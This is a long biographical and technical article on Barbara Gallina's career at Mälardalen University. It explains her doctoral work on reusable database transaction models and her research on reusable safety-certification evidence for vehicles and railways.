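# Barbara Gallina: career and research in dependable software engineering

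## Education, appointments and academic title

Barbara Gallina is Associate Professor (Docent) of Dependable Software Engineering at Mälardalen University in Västerås, Sweden, where she leads the Certifiable Evidences and Justification Engineering group. She studies how the makers of cars, trains, medical devices and factory machines can show that their products are safe and that they have followed the relevant standards and laws. In April 2026, Mälardalen University's *Publications* had 160 entries under her name, 114 of them conference and workshop papers.

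The word "dependable" in Gallina's title is a technical term. Dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust, and it covers reliability, safety, availability and related properties. Gallina's field deals with the reasons for trusting a system, which may be lacking even when it has worked perfectly for years.

### How engineers argue that a system is safe

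The software that controls a car's brakes reads the position of the pedal and the speed of each wheel many times a second, then calculates how much braking force to apply to each wheel. An error could kill someone if the car fails to brake when the driver presses the pedal, or brakes hard on a motorway when nobody has touched the pedal. The brakes are therefore a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure could kill or injure people or damage property or the environment.

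Less obvious parts of a vehicle can affect safety too. Mälardalen University's *Kristina Lundqvist, Chairman of the MDU recruitment committee, Professor*, the staff page of one of Gallina's colleagues, lists two student theses about the safety of a fuel-level display. If the display shows half a tank when the fuel is almost gone, the engine may stop in traffic without warning.

Testing alone cannot establish whether the brake software is safe. Software fails because of mistakes in its design or code rather than wear, and a mistake may have no effect until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. A test fleet could drive for years without encountering that combination. So the maker also writes a safety case (or assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given context.

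The argument for the brakes might start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe in this car model on public roads. The engineers break that claim into narrower ones, for example that no single faulty wheel sensor can trigger full braking. They support each narrower claim with evidence, such as a fault analysis, test results, or a record showing that someone other than the programmer reviewed the code. A sceptical assessor can follow the argument from the main claim down to the evidence and challenge any part that looks weak. The argument depends on context as much as on evidence. If the company puts the same software into a much heavier van, stopping distances change and parts of the argument may no longer hold.

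Compliance means that a product, or the process that produced it, meets the requirements of a standard or a law. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, sets requirements for how a company works as well as for what it builds. The brake engineers therefore need records of who analysed which hazard, who checked the result, and in what order these steps happened.

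Certification is a formal judgement, by an authority or an assessor other than the maker, that a system or process meets a standard or regulation. Not every product is assessed externally, and Mälardalen University's *Certifiable Evidences & Justification Engineering*, the web page of Gallina's group, gives the purpose of the research as certification or self-assessment.

Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, has published a summary of SafeCer, a European research project in which Gallina led a work package. Two of the companies involved, VCE and AVL, had built no safety arguments before the project. By its end, they had built safety cases for significant real systems, and both then continued the work with their own funding. This is the project's account of its own success, so it calls for some caution, but a company's decision to keep funding the work is harder to exaggerate than its praise.

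This paperwork takes skilled people a long time, and next year's car will share most of its brake software with this year's. Gallina has argued throughout her career that engineers can design requirements, evidence and arguments for reuse, much as they already do with software components. This is harder than copying files, as the example of the van shows.

### From Milan to Västerås

Gallina has an M.Sc. in computer engineering and a second-level master's in IT, both from the Politecnico di Milano, according to her Mälardalen University staff page, *Barbara Gallina, Associate Professor*. The second-level master's, an Italian qualification with no exact English counterpart, is a specialised postgraduate course for people who already have a full master's-level degree. It does not replace a doctorate. The university gives no years for either degree.

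Gallina defended her doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg on 22 April 2010 and received the degree of *Docteur en Informatique* (doctor of computer science). The thesis, *PRISMA* (Gallina, 2010), sets out a process for deciding which guarantees a database system should provide when operations fail or interfere with one another.

Mälardalen University does not state when Gallina arrived, but her early papers narrow down the date. *FI4FA* (Gallina and Punnekkat, 2011), which introduced a method for analysing failures in distributed systems, lists Mälardalen's School of Innovation, Design and Engineering as the affiliation of both Gallina and Punnekkat. It was presented at a workshop attached to the Euromicro software engineering conference, which ran from 30 August to 2 September 2011. *Fuzzy-enabled failure behaviour analysis for dependability assessment of networked systems* (Gallina,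 Dimov and Punnekkat, 2011), presented at a conference on 10 and 11 October, gives a Mälardalen e-mail address for her on its title page.

Judging by the address on her conference paper, Gallina had joined Mälardalen by the end of August 2011, about sixteen months after her defence in Luxembourg. Her professional biographies mention no post in between. She may have joined by the spring of 2011 or earlier, since researchers usually submit conference papers months before the meeting, but they can also correct their affiliation in the final version.

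She has worked there ever since. The institution appears as MDH (*Mälardalens högskola*) in older documents and as MDU in newer ones because it changed from a university college to a full university in 2022.

### Visiting appointments

Gallina has held four visiting appointments, two in companies and two at universities.

In 2015 and 2016 she was a visiting researcher at Scania, the Swedish maker of trucks and buses. *Barbara Gallina*, a biography on the website of Athabasca University in Canada, connects the stay with grant SSF-SM14-0013. SSF is the Swedish abbreviation for the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, and SM fits the foundation's "strategic mobility" grants. A stay at a vehicle maker gives a researcher who works on safety arguments easy access to the engineers who must write them.

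Her next visiting position came nearly a decade later, in 2025, when she was a visiting researcher at TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops software for self-driving vehicles. She was also a visiting professor in Toulouse, France, at Université Toulouse Jean Jaurès in 2025 and Université Toulouse Capitole in 2026.

The two Toulouse universities are unusual hosts for an engineer. Jean Jaurès focuses mainly on the humanities and social sciences, and Capitole is best known for law, economics and management. Mälardalen University does not say what Gallina did at either. According to the university, her research since 2024 has included environmental and social sustainability, including ethical concerns and mental health. She has worked on regulatory compliance for much longer. These interests may explain the choice of hosts, but this is a guess based on the timing.

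### Docent, associate professor and professor

English titles for Swedish academics are confusing, because "associate professor" has two meanings and universities do not always make clear which one they intend.

*Docent* is a qualification in a particular subject rather than a job. Swedish universities grant it to researchers who have gone well beyond the doctorate, normally through further research and teaching. For example, Uppsala University's *Four new Docents at the Department* (2024) reports that four researchers in the Department of Information Technology became docents on 28 May 2024, two in computer science with specialisation in embedded systems, one in scientific computing and one in computerised image processing. Some universities translate the title. The University of Gothenburg's *Stefania Galli new Associate Professor in Economic History* uses "Associate Professor (docent)",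 and Galli describes the title as recognition from colleagues.

Elsewhere, "associate professor" is a rank or post that a person can hold together with the docent qualification. The Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm evidently uses it that way, since KTH's *Dejiu Chen* describes the researcher as "a Docent and Associate Professor", which would be redundant if the two titles were the same.

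Mälardalen University's own use of "docent" and "associate professor" varies. Its staff list, *Division of Computer Science and Software Engineering*, lists one person as docent and senior lecturer, another as docent and professor, and a third as associate professor, docent and senior lecturer. It lists Gallina only as "Associate Professor". Her staff page gives her title as "Associate Professor (Docent)", the form Gothenburg uses, and states that she received her docentship from Mälardalen.

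Full professor is the senior academic post, and a docent does not automatically become one. The careers of two other Mälardalen researchers show the steps. According to Mälardalen University's *Christer Norström, Adjunct Professor*, Norström became docent at KTH in 2001 and professor at Mälardalen in 2002. *Alessandro Papadopoulos*, a profile from the Swedish research network ELLIIT, lists him as assistant professor at Mälardalen from 2016, associate professor from 2018 and full professor from 2022. Other people remain associate professors permanently, and an outsider cannot tell why from the title alone.

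Gallina's docentship has no public date. The best evidence for the latest possible date is Mälardalen University's notice for a doctoral defence on 2 October 2018, *Assurance Aware Contract-Based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, which lists the supervisors as Prof. Hans Hansson, Assoc. Prof. Barbara Gallina and Prof. Jan Carlson. The other two supervisors are listed as "Prof.", so "Assoc. Prof." was deliberate. The notice is slightly weaker evidence for the docentship, because it does not use the word *docent*. If "Assoc. Prof." meant the same in 2018 as it does on her staff page now, she had become docent by that October.

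Vinnova's project summary, from an earlier stage in their careers, lists both Gallina and Carlson as "Dr." By the time of the 2018 notice, Carlson was a professor and Gallina an associate professor. Docents also have doctorates, so Gallina may already have been a docent when the summary was written, and it cannot be used to date the start of her docentship.

### Her present title

Mälardalen University lists Gallina as an associate professor, and no public evidence shows that it has made her a full professor. The title appears on the university's division list, the group page and her staff page, and in *Barbara Gallina*, an undated profile on Researchr, a website that academic conferences use. The university's pages are also undated, but the newest paper on the group page is from November 2026 and the newest on her staff page is from December 2026.

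University web pages often go out of date, so the agreement of four of them on Gallina's title is weaker evidence than it seems. The staff page is better evidence than the others because it has clearly been maintained, and its biography includes the 2026 appointment at Toulouse Capitole. The page still lists her as "Associate Professor (Docent)", which would probably have been corrected in the same update if she had been promoted.

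Mälardalen University also publicises its new professors. *Professor's portrait* (2022) is an interview with Anette Hallin, Professor of Business Administration, which the university published about two weeks before installing her at its Academic Ceremony. No similar portrait or appointment notice has been found for Gallina. This suggests, as does the current staff page, that she has not been promoted to professor, but it is weaker evidence because the university may not interview everyone it promotes.

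Gallina remained an associate professor in Sweden while she was a visiting professor in Toulouse, France. The Toulouse appointments could mislead readers about her rank, but a visiting professorship is a temporary position at a host university and does not change the visitor's rank at home. Mälardalen's division list treats "Visiting Professor" as a separate title from "Professor" and gives it to guests such as Edward Lee and Iain Bate.

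Gallina shares the name of her subject with a colleague, Kristina Lundqvist, whom Mälardalen University calls "the Professor of Dependable Software Engineering". Lundqvist took a doctorate at Uppsala in 2000, was on the aeronautics and astronautics faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and came to Mälardalen in 2007, some years before Gallina. She also runs a separate research group on safety-critical engineering. A Swedish university can have several professors in one subject, so Lundqvist's position would not by itself prevent Gallina from holding a similar one. But the two appear on the same division list, Lundqvist as professor and Gallina as associate professor.

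## The doctoral thesis on database transactions

Gallina first argued for systematic reuse in her work on databases. A program that records a sale has to change several pieces of data, and the data can end up contradictory if the program crashes halfway or if another program changes the same data at the same time. Databases guard against this with transactions, groups of operations that they treat as a unit. A transaction model is a set of rules for how operations are grouped and what must be true when they fail, overlap or finish.

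The original model, which Jim Gray published in 1980, has four strong guarantees: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability (ACID). Over the next three decades, researchers weakened one guarantee or another for applications where enforcing all four was impractical. This produced a large, disorderly collection of models. Engineers could search it for a suitable model, but they had no systematic way to compare models or to reuse only part of one.

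In her thesis, Gallina proposes treating all these models as a product line, as a carmaker treats cars that share most of their parts. An engineer would then choose and combine guarantees from a catalogue instead of inventing a new model for each application. She calls a model's mix of guarantees its "ACIDity", and her process for choosing that mix is PRISMA.

### What each guarantee protects

Gallina wrote most of this work with Nicolas Guelfi of the University of Luxembourg. Their book chapter *Reusing Transaction Models for Dependable Cloud Computing* (2012) explains the four guarantees with two numbers.

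A database holds x = 1 and y = 2, under the rule that y must equal 2x. One group of operations, or work-unit, writes x = 10 and then y = 20. Another writes x = 30 and then y = 60. If the second starts after the first finishes, the database ends with x = 30 and y = 60, and the rule holds.

Atomicity means that either all of a work-unit's changes happen or none do. Without it, the work-unit can write x = 10 and stop, which leaves x = 10 and y = 2. Durability means that a finished work-unit's changes are permanent. Without it, a power failure after both writes can erase the new y if that value is still only in volatile memory. Permanent storage then holds x = 10 and y = 2.

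The damage is the same in these two cases, but the remedies differ. Atomicity requires the database to be able to undo half-finished work, while durability requires it to save finished work somewhere safe. An engineer who knows only that the data is wrong cannot tell which guarantee to strengthen, which is a good reason to specify them separately.

Isolation concerns work-units that run at the same time. In the chapter's example, the first work-unit writes x = 10, the second writes x = 30 and y = 60, and then the first writes y = 20. The result is x = 30 and y = 20, which breaks the rule even though both programs are correct and ran to the end. A database can prevent this by running work-units one at a time, or by letting them overlap only if the effect is the same as running them one at a time in some order. Database researchers call such an overlap serialisable.

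Consistency means that each work-unit is correct in itself. If a programmer mistakenly writes one that sets x = 10 and y = 30, the other three guarantees only ensure that it runs in full, without interference from other work-units, and that its incorrect result is permanent.

### Why engineers weaken the guarantees

ACID suits short units of work that access little data, belong to one organisation and can be undone. Gallina and Guelfi collect these conditions from earlier research and point out that cloud computing often does not meet them. A computation may run on computers owned by several companies, each of which wants to decide for itself whether its part has succeeded. All-or-nothing atomicity would make every company wait for a joint decision and obey it.

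One weaker rule is compensation. A travel site that books a flight and a hotel can confirm the hotel at once, then cancel it if the flight booking fails. For a while the customer has a room and no flight, which strict atomicity would not permit. People working on a shared design need weaker isolation because they have to see each other's unfinished changes. Where speed matters most, an application can keep its results in memory, though a crash may erase some of them.

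Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, that networked computers sharing data cannot guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions all at once. When a partition, a communication failure, cuts some of the computers off from the rest, a computer that receives a request must either leave it unanswered or risk giving an out-of-date answer.

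Dan Pritchett argued in a 2008 article that many applications should choose availability and accept temporary inconsistency. Gallina and Guelfi agree that some guarantees must be weakened, but they want engineers to plan this, because loosening one guarantee after another may result in a model that guarantees nothing.

### The case for a product line

A product line is a family of products that share parts. Engineers describe it by what its members have in common and what varies between them. Gallina and Guelfi treat transaction models as such a family. According to them, every model has a structure, made up of one or more types of transaction and the relations between them, and each type has some version of atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. The structures and versions vary from model to model.

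The nested transaction model, which Eliot Moss introduced in 1981, fits this description well. Gray's model has a single type of transaction with all four guarantees. Moss kept that type as a parent and added a child that runs inside it. The child has ordinary atomicity, consistency and isolation, but when it finishes, it passes its results to the parent, which must then make them permanent. An engineer with a specification of Gray's model can therefore get Moss's by adding only a new structure and one weaker form of durability.

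A larger catalogue could save more work. With four versions of each guarantee, engineers would write 16 definitions and could in principle combine them into 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 transaction types. Without a catalogue, they would write much the same definitions over and over. It is reasonable to expect that the models can be divided into reusable definitions, since researchers produced them all by loosening the guarantees of one earlier model.

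But an engineer may not be able to relax one guarantee without undermining another. Suppose an engineer combines strict atomicity and durability with a loose form of isolation that lets one transaction read another's unfinished changes. Transaction B reads a value that transaction A has just written, and B finishes, so its results are permanent. If A then fails, atomicity requires the database to erase A's changes, but B's permanent results still depend on the erased value.

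Some of the 256 combinations will therefore be useless. Gallina anticipated this, and engineers who follow PRISMA must document the dependencies that rule out bad combinations. How much work the catalogue saves depends on how many such dependencies there are. Gallina and Guelfi justify the product line by stating that transaction models have more common features than distinguishing ones, but they do not count either kind.

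### How PRISMA works

PRISMA stands for Process for Requirements Identification, Specification and Machine-supported Analysis. It has two phases. In domain engineering, a team builds the catalogue for the whole family of transaction models, and in application engineering it derives one model from the catalogue. Each phase consists of eliciting the requirements, specifying them in a formal language and checking the specification. The team can repeat the cycle as long as the catalogue is worth maintaining.

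Gallina and Guelfi divide the elicitation for the catalogue among specialists. A concurrency expert covers isolation, and an application expert covers consistency. An expert on failures that happen before a transaction ends covers atomicity, and an expert on failures that happen afterwards covers durability.

The specialists record their knowledge in DRET, the Dependable Requirements Elicitation Template, which is older than the thesis. Gallina and Guelfi developed it in *A Template for Requirement Elicitation of Dependable Product Lines* (2007) for CORRECT, a Luxembourg research project on fault-tolerant software for healthcare. One part is a dictionary of concepts. For each concept, the engineers note whether it is mandatory, optional or one of several alternatives, what it depends on, how someone might misunderstand it and what would then go wrong. The other part describes behaviour step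 by step, with separate entries for how things can fail and how the system should recover.

Gallina and Guelfi tried the template on two imaginary systems for updating the records of patients with type 1 diabetes. In one, the patient keeps a diary on a handheld computer that communicates with the medical team. In the other, the patient keeps a paper diary, which the doctor reviews with them every three weeks. The patient record is mandatory and the two diaries are alternatives. One high-priority entry concerns a patient who misunderstands a column of the diary and fills in the wrong data. A plain list of the software's functions could easily omit that danger, so the template has some value even without the rest of PRISMA. Gallina and Guelfi describe the case as academic and very simple.

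An analyst then turns the completed template into a specification in SPLACID, a language for describing transaction models. SPLACID is based on ACTA, a framework for building transaction models from basic properties that Panos Chrysanthis presented in his 1991 doctoral dissertation. In *SPLACID* (2008), Gallina and Guelfi call ACTA a relevant step towards comparing and reusing weakened guarantees, but find several weaknesses in it. Their language has a stricter grammar, and its vocabulary follows the product line, so an analyst can select an existing version of a guarantee or add a new one.

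A computer can check whether a specification makes sense only if every expression has an exact logical meaning that a tool can work with, which a strict grammar alone does not provide. In *Towards an Alloy Formal Model for Flexible Advanced Transactional Model Development*, Gallina, Guelfi and Kelsen (2009) acknowledge that neither ACTA nor SPLACID gave its expressions such a meaning. They therefore translate SPLACID into Alloy, a logical language with an automatic analyser.

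The Alloy Analyzer searches for histories that satisfy all the rules of a specification. A history is a possible sequence of events, such as reads, writes and the events that mark a transaction as complete. If the analyser finds one, the rules do not contradict each other. A person must then inspect the histories and decide whether they are the ones the application needs. The search only goes up to a size that the analyst sets, so if it finds no history, the limit may just have been too low.

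Gallina and colleagues translated the parts of SPLACID that deal with structure and isolation. They then ran the analyser on the structures of Gray's and Moss's models and on serialisable isolation. This is the best evidence that the approach works technically, although it covers only part of the language, and only models that researchers already understood well.

### An online purchase

In the 2012 chapter, Gallina and Guelfi apply PRISMA to a small example they adapted from Pritchett's article. Three computers each store one piece of data about an online marketplace: the purchase (x), the seller's running total (y) and the buyer's running total (z). To record a purchase of 10, the system must write x, then read and update y, then read and update z.

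Suppose the system loses contact with the third computer after it has updated the seller's total. Failure atomicity, the ordinary all-or-nothing rule, requires the system to undo the purchase and restore the seller's total. Gallina and Guelfi introduce a weaker rule, "all-or-neglect" atomicity, which lets the work finish completely or only in part. Under this rule, the system may keep the purchase and the seller's new total while the buyer's total remains wrong.

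In SPLACID, each rule has its own pair of closing events. Failure atomicity uses *commit* when the work is complete and *abort* when it is not, while all-or-neglect atomicity uses *commit* and *neglect*. The team defines *commit* once and uses it in both. The two rules also share a description of the behaviour, except for the choices at three marked points. The saving is modest, as one would expect from an example with only two products.

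It is unclear how much all-or-neglect atomicity guarantees. Gallina and Guelfi specify that the data will be "eventually consistent", meaning that the records should agree in the end. But they describe no step that would correct the buyer's total, and they enter "None" under recovery scenarios. Compensation, which they discuss earlier in the chapter, does include a repair. The main advantage of all-or-neglect over no atomicity seems to be that the *neglect* event marks the work as unfinished, so another program could find and complete it.

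They also leave out the Alloy step, for lack of space, and describe what they expect the analyser to do. It should permit a history that ends after the update to the seller's total under all-or-neglect atomicity, and forbid it under failure atomicity. They are probably right, since the case is so small. But they also say that PRISMA's effectiveness "should be evident", and an example this small only shows how the steps fit together. Someone would have to do the same job both ways to find out whether PRISMA is faster or more reliable than an experienced engineer's judgement.

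### A percentage for ACIDity

With PRISMA, an engineer can see which guarantees differ between two models, but not how much stricter one model is overall. As future work, Gallina and Guelfi propose a measure:

ACIDity% = forbidden histories / all possible histories

The Alloy Analyzer would generate the histories that a model permits for a particular application. An engineer would then count them and subtract that number from the total to find how many the model forbids.

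The calculation below uses the two work-units from Gallina and Guelfi's first example, but it is not theirs, as they give no worked figures. A writes x = 10 and then y = 20, while B writes x = 30 and then y = 60. Because each must write x before y, the four writes can occur in six orders.

| Order of writes | Final x | Final y | Serialisable? | Strictly sequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes x, A writes y, B writes x, B writes y | 30 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
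| B writes x, B writes y, A writes x, A writes y | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| A writes x, B writes x, A writes y, B writes y | 30 | 60 | Yes | No |
| B writes x, A writes x, B writes y, A writes y | 10 | 20 | Yes | No |
| A writes x, B writes x, B writes y, A writes y | 30 | 20 | No | No |
| B writes x, A writes x, A writes y, B writes y | 10 | 60 | No | No |

A model that requires serialisability forbids two of the six histories, so its ACIDity is 33%. A model that requires strictly sequential execution forbids four, so its ACIDity is 67%. The stricter model scores twice as high but protects the data no better, because both models exclude the two histories that break the rule y = 2x. The other two histories that sequential execution forbids are harmless, so excluding them only adds waiting.

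A higher percentage is not always better. A model that forbade every history would score 100%, but a database that used it could never do anything.

The percentage also depends on the application. If A and B each made three writes instead of two, there would be 20 possible orders, and strictly sequential execution would forbid 18 of them, or 90% instead of 67%. Gallina and Guelfi sensibly allow for this by comparing two models on the same application, but a percentage quoted on its own is of little use to an engineer.

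They hope the measure will also reveal a threshold below which a transaction model is too weak to be worth using. Counting alone seems unlikely to provide one, because it gives the same weight to a history that loses a payment as to one that does no damage, and it doesn't account for how often each would occur.

### Did it save anyone time?

Gallina states in the thesis abstract that PRISMA improves quality and, through reuse, reduces cost and time to market. She mentions no industrial trial or measurements there. In the 2012 chapter, Gallina and Guelfi repeatedly cite the thesis for the full description of the process, the remaining features of the product line and the rules for translating between notations, but never for a case study in a company or a comparison with another method. The thesis probably contains no such results, since a chapter recommending PRISMA to new readers would have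 been the natural place to mention them, but this is only an inference from their absence in the chapter.

The claim about cost also depends on how many transaction models a company needs. In the 2007 paper, Gallina and Guelfi note that a product line is expensive to plan and repays the investment if engineers derive several products from it. A carmaker sells many related cars, but a company that builds one application may need only one transaction model. It would have to pay four kinds of specialist to build a catalogue that it would use once. PRISMA makes more economic sense for a firm that supplies database software to many customers, or for a research community that maintains a shared catalogue.

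Cerone, Bernardi and Gotsman have also recognised the problem that Gallina set out to solve. In *A Framework for Transactional Consistency Models with Atomic Visibility*, they object that people usually state the guarantees of modern databases informally or in different formalisms, and they propose a uniform way to specify them. Their framework is database theory and has none of PRISMA's templates, roles or phases.

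Alloy has also been useful for this kind of work elsewhere. *Reading the Generalized Isolation Level Definitions paper with Alloy*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, uses it to work through isolation definitions by Atul Adya and colleagues. Gallina and Guelfi took one of their suggestions for the cloud from these definitions. At Mälardalen, Cai studied the trade-off between consistent data and timely answers in *Modeling Real-time Transactions in UPPAAL*, and chose a different tool, UPPAAL, because it can check deadlines.

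None of this counts as using PRISMA itself, and there is no public sign that anyone other than Gallina and her co-authors has applied it. The University of Luxembourg put the thesis online in February 2014 and has since counted 103 downloads.

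## Research at Mälardalen on reusable safety evidence

At Mälardalen, Gallina applied the main idea of her thesis to safety standards. Carmakers, train makers and space agencies follow different standards, but these require many of the same steps. She argues that engineers should describe the shared steps once, much as PRISMA's users do with shared database guarantees, and reuse the evidence and arguments that go with them.

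### The group and its projects

The Certifiable Evidences and Justification Engineering group develops languages, methods and measurements for producing and reusing safety evidence. It also studies safety culture in companies and how to argue for several system properties together, such as safety and security.

Mälardalen University lists six academic affiliates, in Brazil, Australia, Norway and Germany, and six from industry. Two of the industrial affiliates work at Bosch, two at Scania, one at the Danish pump maker Grundfos and one at TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Four of these six are responsible for safety or compliance, so they know the paperwork Gallina wants to reduce.

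Gallina did much of this research in large European projects. According to Athabasca University, she led the dependability work packages in SafeCer and CONCERTO. In AMASS, a project on assurance for computer-controlled machines, she was the project's technical manager and also led a work package and a task. Her biography also lists the role of "land coordinator", which probably means coordinator for Sweden, since *land* is Swedish for "country".

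### What two safety standards share

A process line is a product line whose members are processes. In *Towards a Safety-oriented Process Line for Enabling Reuse in Safety Critical Systems* (2012), Gallina, Sljivo and Jaradat build a small one from ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, and EN 50126, a European railway standard. Both are based on IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, so they should overlap somewhat.

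Different wording hides part of the overlap. For example, ISO 26262 has "clauses" about an "item", while EN 50126 has "phases" about a "system". Gallina and her co-authors ignore such differences, as well as differences in the order of tasks that do not affect the resulting documents.

The table shows how the two standards compare on the analysis of hazards, the situations that could lead to harm.

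| Task | Cars (ISO 26262) | Railways (EN 50126) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Classify hazards | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Determine the level of risk | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Set safety goals | Yes | No | None |
| Decide which risks are acceptable | No | Yes | None |
| Set up a hazard log | No | Yes | None |
| Check the analysis | Yes | Yes | Partial |

Suppose a company has certified a control unit for trains and now wants to sell it to a carmaker. It could reuse its argument about how the team identifies hazards and adapt the arguments for the three partly shared tasks. It would need a new argument for the safety goals, which have no counterpart in the railway list. Without a process line, someone would have to compare the two standards closely to work this out, and do so again whenever either one changed.

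The amount of overlap depends heavily on how overlap is defined. Gallina and colleagues call two activities partly common if they share even one aspect, such as a single equivalent task. They chose their definitions to bring out more common elements, because a process line is justified only if common elements outnumber the differences. In the table, only one task in seven matches fully. They also ask whether everything would vary if they looked closely enough, and say that only empirical work can show whether the approach is practical.

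### From a process model to an argument

Engineers can use a description of a process to produce part of a safety case. In the lecture *How to increase efficiency with the certification of process compliance*, Gallina combines process lines with families of reusable arguments and a method for generating arguments from models. She had introduced the generation method, MDSafeCer (Model-Driven Safety Certification), in *A Model-driven Safety Certification Method for Process Compliance* (Gallina, 2014).

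*Deriving Reusable Process-based Arguments from Process Models in the Context of Railway* (Gallina and Provenzano, 2015) applies it to the task of writing a software requirements specification, which states what a train's software must do. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, requires this document. Provenzano worked at the train maker Bombardier Transportation.

First, a process engineer models the task, recording who does the work, what they produce, which tool they use and which guidance they follow. Gallina and Provenzano take these details from the project's safety plan and the other plans it refers to.

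Next, a set of rules turns the model into an argument. The task becomes the main claim, and each element of the task becomes a supporting claim with a place for evidence. Applied to the railway example, Gallina's 2014 rules give the following:

| Element | In the railway example | Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Requirements manager | The manager is certified | CV and course certificates |
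| Work product | Software requirements specification | The document is available | The document itself |
| Tool | IBM DOORS, a requirements database | The tool is qualified | Qualification records |
| Guidance | Software safety requirement guidelines | The team followed the guidelines | A record of where and how |

Finally, a safety expert checks, corrects and completes the argument. If the fault lies in the model, the process engineer fixes the model and regenerates the argument. Gallina calls the generated version "raw" and defeasible, meaning further information could overturn it. She wants to automate the clerical work and leave the judgement to people.

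The expert's check is essential because the rules produce the claim "the tool is qualified" for every tool in the model, whether or not anyone has qualified it. The generated argument is therefore closer to a list of things to prove than to a proof. The list is still useful early in a project. If the safety plan makes nobody responsible for a document, the project team can see the gap while there is still time to appoint someone.

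A process model also describes what people are supposed to do, which may differ from what they did. Under the 2014 rules, the main claim is that the task "has been carried out", but a model made from a plan cannot support that claim by itself. In their written version of the argument, Gallina and Provenzano claim only that the task "has been planned". An assessor would still need dated records of the work.

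*Promoting MBA in the Rail Sector by Deriving Process-related Evidence via MDSafeCer* (2016), by Gallina, Gómez-Martínez and Benac-Earle, is a harder test of MDSafeCer. MBA is an academic method for checking a software design against safety and performance requirements before anyone writes the code. The example is the software that controls a suburban train's doors, with a required safety level of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

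The researchers found that MBA only partly complied with EN 50128. It lacked some required tasks and documents, and it did not specify what qualifications people needed. Its tools were unqualified research prototypes, and the researchers knew of no qualified tools that could directly replace them. They concluded that companies could not use MBA as it stood. Reporting these shortcomings makes the paper more credible, since Gómez-Martínez and Benac-Earle had helped to develop MBA. But the researchers compared MBA with the standard by hand before they generated any argument, so MDSafeCer contributed little to finding the gaps.

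None of the three papers measures how much time MDSafeCer saves. In 2014, Gallina applied the rules by hand and planned a software prototype that would allow a comparison with manual work. By 2016 two prototypes existed, one built into an Austrian certification tool, but Gallina and colleagues still applied the rules by hand and listed the comparison as future work.

### Measuring the overlap

Gallina did measure something related in 2019. Like any product line, a process line costs money up front, so managers need to know in advance whether their processes have enough in common. In *Quantitative evaluation of tailoring within SPICE-compliant security-informed safety-oriented process lines* (Gallina, 2019), she adapts two measures from research on product lines. The size of commonality is the number of elements that all the processes share. Reusability is calculated for each process:

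reusability = shared elements / all elements in that process

Her example is the small part of the European standards for space software that covers how a customer derives software requirements from the requirements for a whole space system. The standards distinguish four levels of criticality, A to D, and each level can come with or without extra security requirements, which gives eight processes.

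All eight processes share 8 elements. The four without security have no others, so their reusability is 8/8, or 1. The four with security have 12 elements, so their reusability is 8/12, or about 0.67, which Gallina gives as 0.6. A team that already has the process without security could reuse all of it and add four elements to get the version with security.

In this part of the standards, the requirements are the same at every criticality level, so the four processes without security are identical and their perfect score is unsurprising. A part in which level A required more than level D would have been a better test. The measure also gives every element the same weight, although one new security analysis might take longer than all eight shared elements together.

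Gallina describes the validation as still "in its embryo stage" and says that nobody had yet tested the approach in depth in industry. She also warns that processes that look very similar in an early design can later diverge through many small changes. The numbers support the conclusion that one small group of space processes overlaps a great deal, but not that a process line would save a space company money.

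In 2012, Gallina and her co-authors proposed managing products, the processes for developing them, and their safety cases as three connected families. By 2019, the AMASS platform gave engineers software for doing this, connecting a tool for managing variation to separate editors for all three. The connection matters because a change in one family can affect the others. If a component takes on a more critical job, for example, its developers may have to follow a stricter process and argue for its safety differently.

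### Good processes and unsafe products

A company can follow every prescribed step and still build something dangerous. In the railway example, even if the manager was certified, the tool was qualified and the document was complete in form, the specification could omit the rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. Passengers could then fall out even though every claim in the generated argument was true.

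Gallina acknowledged this problem when she introduced MDSafeCer. Standards prescribe processes on the assumption that good practice leads to good products, which she notes is not always true. She cites *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 book by Daniel Jackson, Martyn Thomas and Lynette Millett. In the 2016 paper, she and her co-authors cite a case study by Odd Nordland on how difficult it is to argue that a safe process will lead to safe software.

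Her main reply is that a safety case needs one branch about the process and another about the product, and that MDSafeCer produces only part of the process branch. Standards such as ISO 26262 require process evidence anyway, so it makes sense to produce it cheaply. This is a good answer as long as nobody mistakes the process branch for the whole case.

Gallina also argues that process compliance is especially valuable when confidence in the product argument is limited. This is less convincing. A careful process does give some reason for trust then, but that is also when engineers are least able to check whether the process worked.

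Gallina and colleagues add that automation would free time for work on product arguments. It could, but a company might equally use the time to finish sooner or employ fewer safety engineers. Gallina has also worked on product arguments, including with her doctoral student Irfan Sljivo, so the objection applies less to her research as a whole than to MDSafeCer alone.

Reuse raises the separate problem of a changed context, as with the brake software in a heavier van. *Industrial Perspective on Reuse of Safety Artifacts in Software Product Lines* (2019), a conference paper in the Fraunhofer research organisation's repository, says it is still unclear how companies could reuse the safety evidence for components, and that differences between industries and their standards complicate the problem. This general criticism of the field also applies to Gallina's proposal.

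In her 2019 paper, Gallina accepts several limits on reuse. A tool qualified for one level of criticality must be requalified before engineers use it for a more critical task. A person who does a job well in one process may lack the skills for the same job in another. A process line covers only the form of documents, and engineers must deal with the content separately. For example, a train maker's template for recording hazards might suit a carmaker, but the hazards would be different.

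These restrictions make reuse safer, but they also reduce the savings. Filling in the template correctly is probably much more work than designing it.

### From standards to laws

According to Mälardalen University, Gallina has run a project with Bosch and Grundfos on continuous assurance and regulatory compliance since 2022. TRATON, the truck group that owns Scania, joined later. "Continuous" means engineers keep the evidence up to date as the product and the rules change, instead of assembling it once before the product goes on sale.

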